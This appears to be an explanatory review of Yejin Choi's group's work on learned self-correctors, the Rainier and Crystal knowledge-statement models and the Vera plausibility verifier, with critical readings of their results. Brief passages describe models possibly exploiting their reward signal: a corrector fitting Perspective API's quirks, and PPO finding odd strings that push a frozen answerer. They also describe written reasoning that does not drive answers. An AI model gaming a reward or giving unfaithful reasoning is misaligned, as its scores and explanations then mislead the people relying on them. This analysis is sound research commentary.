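# Yejin Choi's work on self-correction, introspective reasoners and the Vera plausibility verifier

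## How can a second model learn to repair a first model's drafts?

Yejin Choi is a professor of computer science at Stanford University who works on natural language processing, the part of artificial intelligence (AI) that deals with human language. She mainly studies common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without stating it. Many people thought the problem almost impossible, according to Stanford HAI's *Yejin Choi* (2025), an interview that marked her move from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Her work on it won a MacArthur Fellowship. She now also runs Noeri, a company for self-improving AI, with Carlos Guestrin. Dina (2026) reported in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* that the company launched in November 2026 with $110 million and that a person approves each change its AI makes.

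Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can write fluently and still make elementary mistakes. In *Catalyzing Discovery*, Morrison gives the example of a cyclist crossing a bridge above nails and broken glass. The tyres are obviously safe, but leading AI systems have answered otherwise. In *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* (spring 2022), Choi called AI "narrow and brittle" and pointed out that language models typically write from left to right. They finish in a single pass, with no step for correcting mistakes.

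Choi then co-wrote four papers on catching or preventing such mistakes. Jiacheng Liu led the papers on Rainier (October 2022) and Crystal (October 2023), two systems that generate background knowledge before they answer. Liu and Wenya Wang led the paper on Vera (May 2023), which scores how plausible a statement is. Sean Welleck and Ximing Lu led the paper on self-correction (October 2022).

A *generator* writes the first draft, and a *corrector*, a separately trained model, writes an improved version of it. A *verifier* only judges finished outputs. A *value function* scores how good an output is, often by checking it against a *gold answer*, the answer marked as correct in a dataset. *Reinforcement learning* trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well.

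### Learning from better and worse drafts

In *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022) split writing into two steps. The generator reads an input x and produces a draft y₀. The corrector reads both and produces the output y. The probability of a given output is then

p(y | x) = Σ p₀(y₀ | x) × pθ(y | y₀, x)

where the sum runs over every draft the generator might have written. Nobody can compute that sum in practice, so the system takes one draft and one correction of it, and can feed the result back to the corrector for another round. The generator never changes. Only θ, the corrector's parameters, do. This was a practical attraction in 2022, because outsiders could use a model like GPT-3 through OpenAI's interface but could not freely retrain it.

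The corrector is hard to train because most tasks have no collection of flawed drafts with their corrections. Welleck and colleagues get around this by having the generator attempt each training problem many times and comparing the attempts with one another.

For arithmetic word problems, for example, the generator writes a short program that prints the answer. The value function gives a program 1 if it prints the gold answer and 0 otherwise. The scored drafts go into a pool, and the algorithm pairs drafts for the same problem that have different scores, using the worse draft as the input and the better one as the target. If the generator writes ten programs for a problem and gets three right, that yields 21 pairs. If all ten are wrong, there are no pairs unless the researchers add the dataset's own solution to the pool, which the method allows.

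Some pairs make better lessons than others. A right program that closely resembles the wrong one shows which line to change, whereas a right program that takes another route altogether is just a different solution. For a given draft y, the algorithm therefore picks a target y′ with probability proportional to

exp(α × (v(y′) − v(y)) + β × s(y, y′))

Here v is the value function, s measures similarity, and the researchers choose the constants α and β to weight improvement and closeness. In the conference version, Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2023) specify that s compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

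Suppose a wrong program can be paired with two correct ones, whose similarities to it are 0.9 and 0.3, and α = β = 1. The gain is the same for both, so it cancels out. That leaves weights of e^0.9 ≈ 2.46 and e^0.3 ≈ 1.35, so the algorithm picks the closer program about 65% of the time. Raising β to 5 would increase that to about 95%. In arithmetic, every pair joins a wrong program to a correct one, so the gain is always 1, α has no effect, and the choice depends only on similarity.

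Ordinary fine-tuning on the sampled pairs trains the corrector to assign a higher probability to the better draft, given the problem and the worse draft. The corrector then rewrites drafts from the pool, the value function scores the rewrites, and these join the pool for the next round. Welleck and colleagues call this last step exploration, and it can add correct answers that the generator never found by itself.

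The closest precedent was a 2021 method by Michihiro Yasunaga and Percy Liang for repairing computer code. According to Welleck and colleagues, it needed a source of broken examples and a pass-or-fail score. Their own method uses the generator's failures as bad examples and accepts any numerical score, so it can be used on tasks where quality is a matter of degree.

### Arithmetic programs

Welleck and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. All the scores date from 2022 and come from GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-3, which later models surpassed long ago, so the comparisons within each experiment matter more than the absolute scores.

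For arithmetic, the generator and corrector were both 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo models. The researchers first fine-tuned the generator on the task, and the corrector began as a copy of it. They used three sets of problems: MultiArith, which contains simple word problems; "Multitask", which combines MultiArith with three similar datasets; and GSM8K, a harder collection of grade-school mathematics.

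They also ran the corrector in two ways. In one, it rewrote every draft once. In the other, the *oracle setting*, it rewrote only the wrong drafts, which is impossible in real use because it requires the correct answer at test time. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, and its last column is calculated from the others.

| Problems | Generator alone | Corrector on every draft | Oracle setting | Right drafts spoiled |
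|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 60.00 | 98.33 | 99.17 | about 1% |
| Multitask | 49.02 | 73.53 | 78.24 | about 10% |
| GSM8K | 8.57 | 21.26 | 24.22 | about 35% |

The gains are large for such small models. On GSM8K, the generator and corrector beat a single fine-tuned GPT-Neo of 2.7 billion parameters, which scored 18.80%, even though the two together have slightly fewer parameters. In one problem, the generator had to calculate how many hours a woman spends in 30 days grooming two dogs at 20 minutes each. Its program multiplied the three numbers and printed 1,200, the answer in minutes. The corrector inserted a line that divides by 60.

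The gap between the last two GSM8K scores suggests that the corrector also spoils some right drafts. In the oracle setting it changes only wrong drafts, so the whole rise from 8.57 to 24.22 comes from repairs. Applying it to every draft gives 21.26. If both scores come from the same corrector, the missing 2.96 points must be drafts that were right until the corrector rewrote them, or about a third of the original 8.57. (Another table in the paper gives 23.96 for what looks like the same oracle test, so runs varied a little, but by much less than this gap.) The corrector repaired only about 17% of the wrong drafts, but the score still rose because the generator produced nearly eleven wrong drafts for every right one.

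A likely cause is the pairing rule. When programs are scored 0 or 1, every training input is a wrong program, so the corrector gets no examples of right drafts that it should leave alone. In *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025) tested the obvious remedy of adding such examples. They used two small models, factual questions, and a more general algorithm that includes Welleck and colleagues' as a special case. In the configuration nearest to the original, the extra examples did not raise either model's best score. Phi3-mini stayed at 37.4%, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B went from 21.2% to 20.6%. These are overall accuracies, so the corrector may have spoiled fewer right answers but also repaired fewer wrong ones.

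The same problem applies to the paper's most striking result. Welleck and colleagues applied the small arithmetic corrector, trained only on GPT-Neo's drafts, to GPT-3 Instruct, a model with perhaps 130 times as many parameters. GPT-3 Instruct's GSM8K score rose from 36.80% to 45.00%. A corrector trained on GPT-3 Instruct's own drafts did only slightly better, reaching 45.92%, which suggests that skill at repairing programs transfers from one generator to another.

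But all the GPT-3 arithmetic scores come from the oracle setting, where the corrector revises only drafts already known to be wrong. It gained 8.2 points there. If it revised every draft, spoiling about 22% of GPT-3 Instruct's right answers would cancel that gain. It spoiled about 35% of GPT-Neo's, and at that rate GPT-3 Instruct's final score would be near 32%, worse than with no corrector. The corrector may well do less damage to GPT-3's programs, which were probably cleaner to begin with, but Welleck and colleagues give no figure for it. Their result shows that a small model can fix some of a much larger model's known mistakes, but not that it improves the larger model in use.

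### Required words and toxic text

The second task avoids this difficulty because a program can check the output without a gold answer. The generator has to write text that includes certain words or facts, and the value function is coverage, the percentage of them that appear. The corrector made up to three attempts and stopped once nothing was missing.

On E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions, coverage rose from 91.50% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 to 98.77% with the corrector. NeuroLogic-A*, a search procedure that steers a model towards the required words as it writes, reached 96.97%. Human raters found the corrected text about as fluent as the original (2.98 against 2.94 on a three-point scale), though they judged only 100 examples. On CommonGen, where the task is to work a few everyday words into one sentence, the corrector raised coverage less, from 91.38% to 94.58%. NeuroLogic-A* and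 a simpler search procedure, NeuroLogic, did better alone, at about 97.8%. The corrector matched that figure when Welleck and colleagues combined it with NeuroLogic, and the combination took 2.24 seconds a sentence, against 19.24 for NeuroLogic-A*.

The third task was to continue text without being offensive. The generator was an ordinary GPT-2, and the corrector was a second GPT-2 of the same size. The value function was the toxicity score from Perspective API, Google's automatic classifier of abusive language. After training on 85,000 prompts, the researchers tested the pair on 10,000 others, generating 25 continuations for each. The probability that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 0.520 to 0.026. Fluency barely declined, and variety fell slightly.

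The test scores also came from Perspective. A corrector trained against one classifier may learn to avoid whatever that classifier flags, including its false alarms, and to keep whatever it misses. A test with the same classifier cannot distinguish this from a real improvement. The comparison with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and Quark, is more reliable because they also trained on a toxicity score. The corrector lowered this kind of score more than either PPO, which reached 0.044, or Quark, which reached 0.035. The experiment does not show how much less offensive a human reader would find the corrector's text.

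One of the published examples also shows that the score doesn't measure whether a correction keeps the draft's content. The prompt ends as a politician named Waters is about to describe the Trump administration, and GPT-2 continued with a string of insults. The corrected version replaces all of this with Waters dismissing the administration's support for a trade agreement. That counts as a success for open-ended continuation, but keeping the same content in politer words would require a different value function.

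The toxicity corrector is better evidence than the arithmetic one that correctors can work with larger models. Welleck and colleagues applied it to every output of GPT-3 Instruct, without first picking out the ones that needed correction, and toxicity fell from 0.275 to 0.023.

### How much of this is self-correction?

Welleck and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered. On the Multitask problems, the full system scored 78.24%, again using the oracle. Choosing pairs at random instead of favouring close ones lowered the score by only one point. Dropping the rule that the target must score higher than the input lowered it by sixteen, to 62.35%. On CommonGen, the same change removed nearly all of the corrector's gain. Without exploration, the GSM8K score fell from 23.96% to 17.60%.

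Training the corrector depends on knowing which of two drafts is better. In the main experiments, this information came from gold answers, word counts and Perspective's scores, and no model judged its own work. The corrector learned to write the kind of text that scored better on these measures.

The corrector is a second model, so the "self" in "self-corrector" refers to the pair. Welleck, Lu and colleagues define the term on their poster as "Self-corrector = generator + learned corrector". The arithmetic corrector comes closest to the everyday meaning of self-correction because it started as a copy of the generator. Using a small GPT-Neo to correct GPT-3 is much further from that meaning.

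Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found that researchers use the term for very different things. In the strict sense, a model refines its own answers by itself, while the broad sense, which the survey adopts, also allows outside tools and extra training. Kamoi and colleagues class the GPT-3 experiments as "cross-model" correction, which cannot show whether a model can improve its own answers. They class the others as "unfair" comparisons, meaning that the corrector had information that could also have been used to write a better first draft.

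That second criticism has some merit. The corrector learned from a growing pool of scored programs, and Welleck and colleagues do not report how a generator trained on the same pool would have done. The closest evidence in their tables favours them. Ansong Ni and colleagues had trained the larger GPT-Neo on extra programs that it sampled itself, and its GSM8K score rose only from 18.80% to 19.50%. But that was a different model with a different pool, so the comparison is not conclusive. Other researchers later tried to train a single model to both write and correct drafts.

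In a final experiment, the corrector received written comments as well as a draft. For arithmetic, GPT-3 wrote the comments, such as a note that the program had left out one of the numbers. With up to five rounds of correction, the Multitask score was 74.31% without comments and 81.76% with them. But GPT-3 was given the gold solution at test time as well as in training, and when a program was right its comment was "Correct", which in effect marked the draft as one to leave alone. The gap between correcting everything and the oracle setting shrank accordingly, from 5.5 points to 0.6. Welleck and colleagues acknowledge that the solution may have leaked through the comments, and offer the arithmetic result only as a test of whether written feedback could work.

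## Does writing down background knowledge first improve a model's answers?

Welleck and colleagues' corrector repairs a draft after the generator has written it, whereas Jiacheng Liu and colleagues tried to prevent mistakes by having a model write down a relevant fact before it answers. *CRYSTAL* (Liu, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what comes from cows. The options include pork, rice, corn and "nutritious fluid", which is the correct answer. A model trained to answer directly picked pork. The paper's model, Crystal, first wrote "Cows produce milk" and then picked "nutritious fluid".

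Liu and colleagues call the writing step *knowledge introspection*, by which they mean only generating a statement of background knowledge relevant to the question. Despite the name, the statement need not describe the model's internal states, and it may be false.

### Rainier

*RAINIER* (Liu, Hallinan and colleagues, 2022) describes the earlier system, Rainier, a T5 model with 0.77 billion parameters trained to read a question and its answer options and write a statement of background knowledge. UnifiedQA, an existing question-answering model of the same size, then reads the question and the statement and picks an answer. UnifiedQA stays frozen while Rainier is trained.

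As with the corrector, there was no existing training data, because commonsense datasets rarely include the knowledge that a question requires. Liu and colleagues first showed Curie, a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, a few worked examples for each kind of question. They then sampled 20 statements from Curie for every training question and fine-tuned Rainier to imitate them. This taught Rainier the form of a knowledge statement, but not which statements help a model answer the question.

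For that they used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that moves a model in small steps towards outputs with higher rewards. Let S(a) be the average log-probability that UnifiedQA assigns to the words of answer a. The margin m is S for the gold answer minus S for its best rival, so UnifiedQA answers correctly when m is positive. The reward for a statement is

r = ½ × [tanh(m with the statement) − tanh(m without it)]

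The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. A statement that moves the margin from −1 to +1 turns a wrong answer into a right one, and its reward is ½ × (0.76 + 0.76) ≈ 0.76. Moving the margin from +1 to +3 is an equally large change, but the reward is only about 0.12 because UnifiedQA's answer was already right. A statement that moves the margin from +1 to −1 gets a reward of about −0.76.

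PPO could in principle discover strange strings of words that happen to push UnifiedQA towards the right answer. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward:

β × log(p(k | q) / p₀(k | q))

Here k is the statement, q is the question, p is the current Rainier's probability of writing k, and p₀ is the probability under the version that had only imitated GPT-3. With β = 0.2, if k is ten times as likely under the current Rainier as under that earlier version, its reward falls by about 0.46. This is a substantial reduction because the researchers rescale the rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 at the start of PPO training. Averaged over many statements, the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

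At test time there is no gold answer to calculate a reward from. Rainier writes ten statements, and UnifiedQA answers the question once with each of them and once with none. The system keeps the answer that UnifiedQA gives the highest probability, along with the statement that led to it. This selects for confidence, so the system can choose a false statement if it leads UnifiedQA to give a wrong answer a high enough probability.

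### How much Rainier helped

A dataset is *seen* if Rainier trained on its training questions and *unseen* otherwise. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on questions held back from training. The middle row is calculated from the individual scores.

| Datasets | UnifiedQA alone | With GPT-3 Curie's statements | With Rainier's statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five seen datasets in the main results | 55.07 | 59.54 | 60.36 |
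| All ten seen test sets | 60.45 | 63.04 | 62.58 |
| Four unseen datasets | 39.59 | 45.00 | 41.53 |

Liu and colleagues report that Rainier can generate better knowledge than GPT-3 Curie, which has about 16 times as many parameters. That holds for the five seen datasets in their main results. UnifiedQA had already trained on the other three seen datasets, which make up five test sets, and Rainier's statements slightly lowered every score there. Curie does better overall across all ten seen test sets. On the unseen datasets, Curie's statements raised the average score by 5.4 points, compared with 1.9 for Rainier's.

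In the later Crystal experiments, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of T5 model to answer the questions directly, which provides a more demanding comparison. On the five datasets where Rainier did best, this model averaged 67.29%, about seven points more than UnifiedQA with Rainier's help. UnifiedQA had never trained on those datasets, though Rainier's reward had used their gold answers. If the answering model could be retrained, training it directly on those gold answers would have improved accuracy more than using them to train Rainier.

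Rainier is more useful when the answering model can't be changed. Its statements also improved the answers of three other sizes of UnifiedQA, including one with about four times Rainier's parameters, and of Unicorn, a different commonsense model. This makes it less likely that Rainier had merely learned the quirks of the model that supplied its reward.

The training needed both imitation and PPO. Imitation alone brought the average on the five main datasets to 57.00%, and PPO added 3.36 points. PPO without imitation gave 53.68%, which is worse than using no statements. The exact form of the reward mattered less. Rewarding the rise in the gold answer's probability did slightly better on seen datasets (60.69%) and slightly worse on unseen ones (40.91%).

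Three experts also read up to 100 of the selected statements from each of eight datasets. They judged 64% factually correct and 25% incorrect, and could not decide on the rest. In this sample, 420 of Rainier's statements turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 246 turned a right answer into a wrong one. Without knowing which statements had which effect, the experts rated 84% of the first group as helpful and 62% of the second as harmful, so UnifiedQA's answers usually changed in the direction a human reader would expect.

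Some of Rainier's statements were hardly background knowledge. For a riddle about something that causes bad breath and frightens blood-suckers, it supplied the fact that garlic is a strong-smelling food. But for a riddle about who killed a man in a shop, it wrote that the doctor had killed him, which is just a guess at the answer. Liu and colleagues later used Vera to filter out implausible statements.

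Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) also reused Rainier in *Don't throw away your value model!*, a paper on search. PPO training produces a second network that estimates from a half-written text how large its eventual reward will be. Researchers usually discard this network after training, but *Don't throw away your value model!* uses it to guide the search. Before adding each new piece of text, the system explores several continuations and favours those with the best estimates. With Rainier, this raised average accuracy on the five main datasets from 58.69% to 59.11%. The paper describes Rainier's statements as 12% more useful, because the gain over having no statement grew from 3.62 to 4.04 points. However, ordinary Rainier had scored 60.36% in its original paper, and the 1.67-point drop from that score is about four times as large as the improvement from search. Liu, Cohen and colleagues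 suggest that the computing environment and random variation may explain the drop.

### Crystal: one model in two modes

UnifiedQA never learned to use Rainier's statements. Liu and colleagues addressed this in Crystal by using a single T5 model both to write statements and to pick answers. A marker at the end of the input determines which task the model does.

Crystal also starts by imitating statements, this time from davinci, a larger version of GPT-3, and learns to answer from them. Training then alternates between the two modes. For 500 iterations, PPO trains the model to write more useful statements. For the next 500, ordinary fine-tuning trains it to pick the correct answer, given the question and a statement it has just written. This cycle repeats, so the model's statements and answers adapt to each other. Because one model does both jobs, PPO keeps only two models in memory instead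 of Rainier's four, which made it practical to train a version with 11 billion parameters.

Crystal's reward has the same form as Rainier's, except that the margins come from the probabilities Crystal assigns in its own answering mode. Liu and colleagues call this "self-feedback", but it still depends on the dataset's gold answers, because a margin is the gold answer's score minus that of the highest-scoring other answer.

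Crystal is never trained to answer a question without first writing a knowledge statement. Liu and colleagues left out this training on purpose, because a model that can answer directly may learn to ignore the statements it writes. When they added it to the imitation stage of the smallest model, average accuracy fell from 66.16% to 65.36%. The drop fits their explanation, though they describe this kind of shortcut only as the probable cause.

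The next table separates the effect of writing statements from that of reinforcement learning. It gives average accuracy on the ten seen test sets, and its last column is calculated from the others.

| Parameters | Direct answering | Statements, no reinforcement learning | Full Crystal | Reinforcement learning's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million | 65.07 | 66.16 | 66.74 | 35% |
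| 3 billion | 75.84 | 77.79 | 78.33 | 22% |
| 11 billion | 82.49 | 84.08 | 84.58 | 24% |

Crystal made most of its gain before self-feedback began, whereas PPO supplied nearly two-thirds of Rainier's improvement on the main datasets. A likely reason is that Crystal's answering mode learns directly from the gold answers, which leaves less for the reward to add.

Even the larger part of the gain may not come entirely from writing down a relevant fact first. Unlike the direct-answering model, Crystal had learned from davinci's statements. It also writes ten statements per question and combines the resulting answers, so it has more than one attempt. Liu and colleagues do not measure these effects separately.

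On 15 unseen datasets, Crystal beat direct answering by 2.0 points at the smallest size, 4.3 at the middle size and 3.5 at the largest. These gains are larger than those on the seen datasets, so Crystal learned more than the answers to familiar kinds of question. The 11-billion-parameter version gained 15 points on PROST, a test of physical reasoning, and lost about a point or less on four other datasets.

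### Does the statement explain the answer?

Liu and colleagues also argue that the statements make Crystal's reasoning easier to interpret. To test this, three experts read 100 examples, four from each dataset, and classified how each statement related to Crystal's answer. The experts agreed with one another only moderately.

In 34% of cases, the statement could form part of a non-trivial argument for the answer. In 19% it only paraphrased the question and answer together, and in 31% it was on topic but supported no option. The rest repeated the question (5%), or were irrelevant or contradicted the answer (11%). Liu and colleagues conclude that Crystal's reasoning has good interpretability in most cases, but they can reach a majority only by counting some of the weaker categories.

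Even the 34% shows only that the statement *could* support the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes sufficiency, meaning that the written reasoning could determine the answer, from necessity, meaning that the answer depends on it. The experts' labels measure something close to sufficiency. A model can choose an answer from the question alone and still write a sentence that happens to justify it.

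In two of Crystal's own examples, the model's answer does not follow from the statement it wrote. Asked what an anemometer measures, Crystal correctly wrote that it measures wind speed and direction, but then chose air pressure. The direct-answering model got this question right. When asked what one needs to calculate the length from one's big toe to one's little toe, Crystal wrote that a calculator is used to calculate lengths, but chose the tape measure.

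A better test is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. Rainier's results come close to this test because UnifiedQA answers the same question with and without a statement, and many of its answers change. Liu and colleagues report no experiment that alters Crystal's statements, but other researchers have since run such tests on newer models.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, altered one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The model then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (mathematics problems), 22.3% on MMLU (a broad exam of academic knowledge) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). In the other cases it ignored or corrected the altered step. The BIG-Bench Hard figure is probably too high, because in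 a random sample human annotators put the rate at 24% where the automatic labels gave 44%. The annotators' rate was still higher than their rates for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%). The written steps had more influence on tasks that the model found harder.

A similar pattern appears in much larger models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS from the models' internal activity while they were still writing. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probes could often identify the answer long before it was clear from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this gap was smaller, especially for DeepSeek-R1.

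Commonsense questions are usually closer to recall than to graduate science, so a model that can already answer the question about cows may get little from writing "Cows produce milk", even though the sentence looks like its reason. Crystal's training is meant to prevent this by leaving out practice at direct answering, and some evidence suggests that training can tie answers more closely to the written steps. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) examined two-digit multiplication problems on which training appeared to have changed the models' method. Interfering with the intermediate products affected the outcome in 29% of cases before training and 72% afterwards. A similar intervention on two-step factual questions had about the same effect before and after training.

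*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) is the closest modern counterpart to Rainier's experiment. It studied simple factual questions, using models that can answer with or without written reasoning. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, was 26.2% with this filler, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Some of the benefit of writing first can therefore come from the extra computation rather than the content of the text. The Rainier and Crystal experiments had no such control, although Gekhman and colleagues note that early studies found no benefit from filler in older models.

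Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had recalled, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the same model with its reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. The facts also helped more than filler of similar length, so their content mattered too. In one case, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly but could when given a list of the first nine. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, likewise argue that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored. If so, "Cows produce milk" may cue the answer without being a step in an argument.

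Through the same mechanism, false statements make the model less accurate. Gekhman and colleagues found that Gemini answered correctly 41.4% of the time on SimpleQA-Verified when all the facts it recalled were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, another factual test, it answered correctly 71.1% and 32.2% of the time. Hard questions account for part of the gap, since they tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. In a simulation, keeping only the attempts whose facts were all correct raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. To identify those attempts, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash itself check each fact, this time using web search.

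## Can a separate model judge whether a statement is plausible?

Gemini could check its recalled facts because it had web search, but common sense is often hard to look up because people rarely write it down. *VERA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a verifier for this kind of knowledge. Vera takes one sentence and, without looking anything up, returns a score from 0 to 1 for how plausible the sentence is. For example, in February 2023 ChatGPT wrote that a marble would sink in a bowl of mercury because the marble is much less dense than mercury. Vera gives that sentence 0.04 and a corrected version, in which the marble floats, 0.96.

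Vera is meant for sentences that make sense without further context, are either correct or incorrect, and depend on knowledge that most people share. "Ljubljana is the capital of Slovenia" falls outside its scope because it is an encyclopedic fact. Such claims suit a fact verifier, which checks whether a document supports a claim. A fact verifier can confirm an obscure claim, but it will also accept a false one if the document contains the same mistake. Vera doesn't use a document, so its score can only reflect how well a sentence fits what the model learned in training.

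### Seven million true and false statements

Everyday text isn't labeled true or false, so Liu and colleagues converted existing datasets into labeled statements. An automatic tool merges each question with each of its answer options. A question about what comes from cows would yield "Nutritious fluid comes from cows" as a correct statement and "Rice comes from cows" as an incorrect one. Nineteen question sets supplied about 400,000 statements in 200,000 groups, with one group per question.

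Two knowledge bases, Atomic2020 and GenericsKB, supplied another 6 million statements. Their entries are mostly correct, so the researchers made three false versions of each by replacing its subject with a random one. Most of these are easy to recognize as false, but a few happen to be true. For example, "Bicycles have two wheels" could become "Scooters have two wheels", a true statement labeled false. Because of this noise, the researchers trained Vera on the knowledge bases first and the question sets second, which worked better than mixing them or using only one.

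The wrong answers that people write for exams and datasets can have patterns that reveal they are wrong. For nine of the question sets, the researchers therefore had a small language model write 50 answers to each question. They kept the three answers with the lowest probability under the model, as long as each was below 0.15. Adding these falsehoods improved results on unseen benchmarks but slightly lowered accuracy on seen ones.

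### What the three losses teach

Liu and colleagues built Vera from the encoder of a T5 model. The encoder has about 5 billion parameters and turns a statement into a list of numbers, h. A final layer then reduces h to a single number, the logit z. The score is s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), so a logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, the dividing line between "correct" and "incorrect".

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. Vera's is a weighted sum of three:

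L = L_binary + L_group + 0.1 × L_contrast

The binary loss treats each statement separately. It is −log(s) for a correct statement and −log(1 − s) for an incorrect one, so a confident mistake costs a lot. The group loss compares the statements from one question:

L_group = −log(e^(z*) / Σ e^(z))

Here z* is the logit of the correct statement, and the sum runs over the whole group.

Suppose a correct statement has a logit of 3 and its incorrect rival has a logit of 2. The order is right, so the group loss is only 0.31. But the false statement still scores 0.88, which gives it a binary loss of 2.13. Adding the same number to both logits would leave the group loss unchanged, so only the binary loss teaches Vera where to put the cutoff between true and false statements. Consistent with this, removing the binary loss in experiments hurt performance most on yes/no questions, while the group loss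 helped most on multiple-choice ones.

The contrastive loss works on h instead of the score. It pulls together the representations of statements that have the same label and pushes apart those with opposite labels, even when the sentences look alike. Removing it mainly hurt performance on unseen datasets.

### From scores to confidence

*Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a verifier is well calibrated, about 70% of the statements it scores near 0.7 are true. Vera was overconfident in early experiments, so after training, the researchers divided every logit by a constant T, called the temperature. A logit of 2 normally gives a score of 0.88. With T = 2, the logit becomes 1 and the score falls to 0.73. Dividing by T never changes how two statements rank or moves a score across 0.5, so accuracy stays the same.

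Liu and colleagues sorted predictions into ten bins by score and compared each bin's average score with the share of its statements that were true. They chose the T that made the average gap smallest on the seen datasets. The average gap was then at most 3 percentage points on the question benchmarks, including unseen ones, and at most 8 points on three collections of machine-written knowledge. These are averages over many statements, so a single score can still be badly wrong.

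### Vera against its 2023 rivals

Vera answers a multiple-choice question by scoring the statement made from each option and choosing the option with the highest score. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last column, calculated from individual benchmark scores, covers the four benchmarks with yes/no questions. These four are also included in the other columns.

| Verifier | Seen | Unseen, similar tasks | Unseen, less similar tasks | Yes/no only |
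|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 85.51 | 81.65 | 83.37 | 78.1 |
| Flan-T5 | 79.50 | 77.62 | 78.89 | 76.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.41 | 71.03 | 78.87 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4 | 72.35 | 77.40 | 70.29 | 85.5 |
| ChatGPT | 62.11 | 61.20 | 62.83 | 79.4 |

Vera's lead over Flan-T5 is solid because Flan-T5 had 11 billion parameters and was trained on 11 of the 12 benchmarks that were not in Vera's training data.

The lead over GPT-4 is much less so. OpenAI's interface did not reveal the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to "yes" and "no", so Liu and colleagues scored each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0, then added a little random noise to break ties. If GPT-4 accepted two options as plausible, chance decided between them. The researchers warn that this may underestimate GPT-4, and the yes/no benchmarks suggest that it does. Ties can't occur there, and GPT-4 beat Vera on all four. (GPT-4's scores are whole percentages,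 which suggests samples of about 100 questions each.)

Another experiment indicates that GPT-4 knew much more common sense than the comparison with Vera implies. On CommonsenseQA, a general multiple-choice set, GPT-4 scored 43% in Vera's format, while Vera scored 78%. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) gave a later version of GPT-4 ten worked examples and then all the options at once. It chose the gold answer 84.3% of the time on a sample from the same set.

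Vera also loses some accuracy on multiple-choice questions because it scores each option separately. Liu and colleagues trained a similar T5 model on the same multiple-choice data to choose among all the options, and it beat Vera by 1.5 points on the seen benchmarks. But that model needs a question and a list of options, whereas Vera can score any sentence another system writes.

Much of Vera's accuracy appears to come from training on the question sets. *CANDLE* (2024) reports that a version trained on the ATOMIC knowledge base averaged 66.9% on five question sets. The full Vera, which had trained on four of the five, averaged 84.5%. Adding machine-written knowledge to the ATOMIC version's training raised its average only to 69.4%.

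### Filtering statements and catching errors

A verifier can also filter a generator's output. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 and Rainier write background knowledge, discarded every statement that Vera scored at 0.5 or below, and passed the rest to UnifiedQA. Across ten datasets, GPT-3's statements raised UnifiedQA's average accuracy by 6.99 points without filtering and by 10.22 points with it. For Rainier's statements, the gain rose from 1.33 to 4.43 points. Liu and colleagues describe these as increases of 46% and 233% in usefulness, but filtering added a little over three points in both cases. Rainier's percentage is larger because its unfiltered gain was smaller.

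Vera had trained on questions from all ten datasets, so the filter added knowledge that UnifiedQA lacked. Vera alone averages 84.2% on the same datasets, well above the 70.67% that UnifiedQA reached with GPT-3's filtered statements. Filtering, like Rainier itself, therefore makes most sense when the answering model can't be changed. A harder test used 591 human-labelled statements from Rainier, none of which Vera had trained on. In that test, Vera separated true statements from false ones about as well as Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 did.

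For a test closer to real use, the researchers collected 27 commonsense errors by ChatGPT that people had posted online, and wrote a correction for each. Vera flagged errors with 91% precision (the share of flagged statements that were wrong) and 74% recall (the share of errors it flagged). Those percentages are consistent with Vera catching 20 errors, missing 7 and wrongly flagging 2 corrections.

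Half the statements in this test were wrong, which makes Vera's precision higher than it would be if errors were rarer. If only 5% of a chatbot's statements were wrong, Vera would, at the same rates, catch 37 of the 50 errors in 1,000 statements but also flag about 70 correct statements, so two-thirds of its warnings would be false alarms. This estimate is rough because it is based on only two false alarms in the test.

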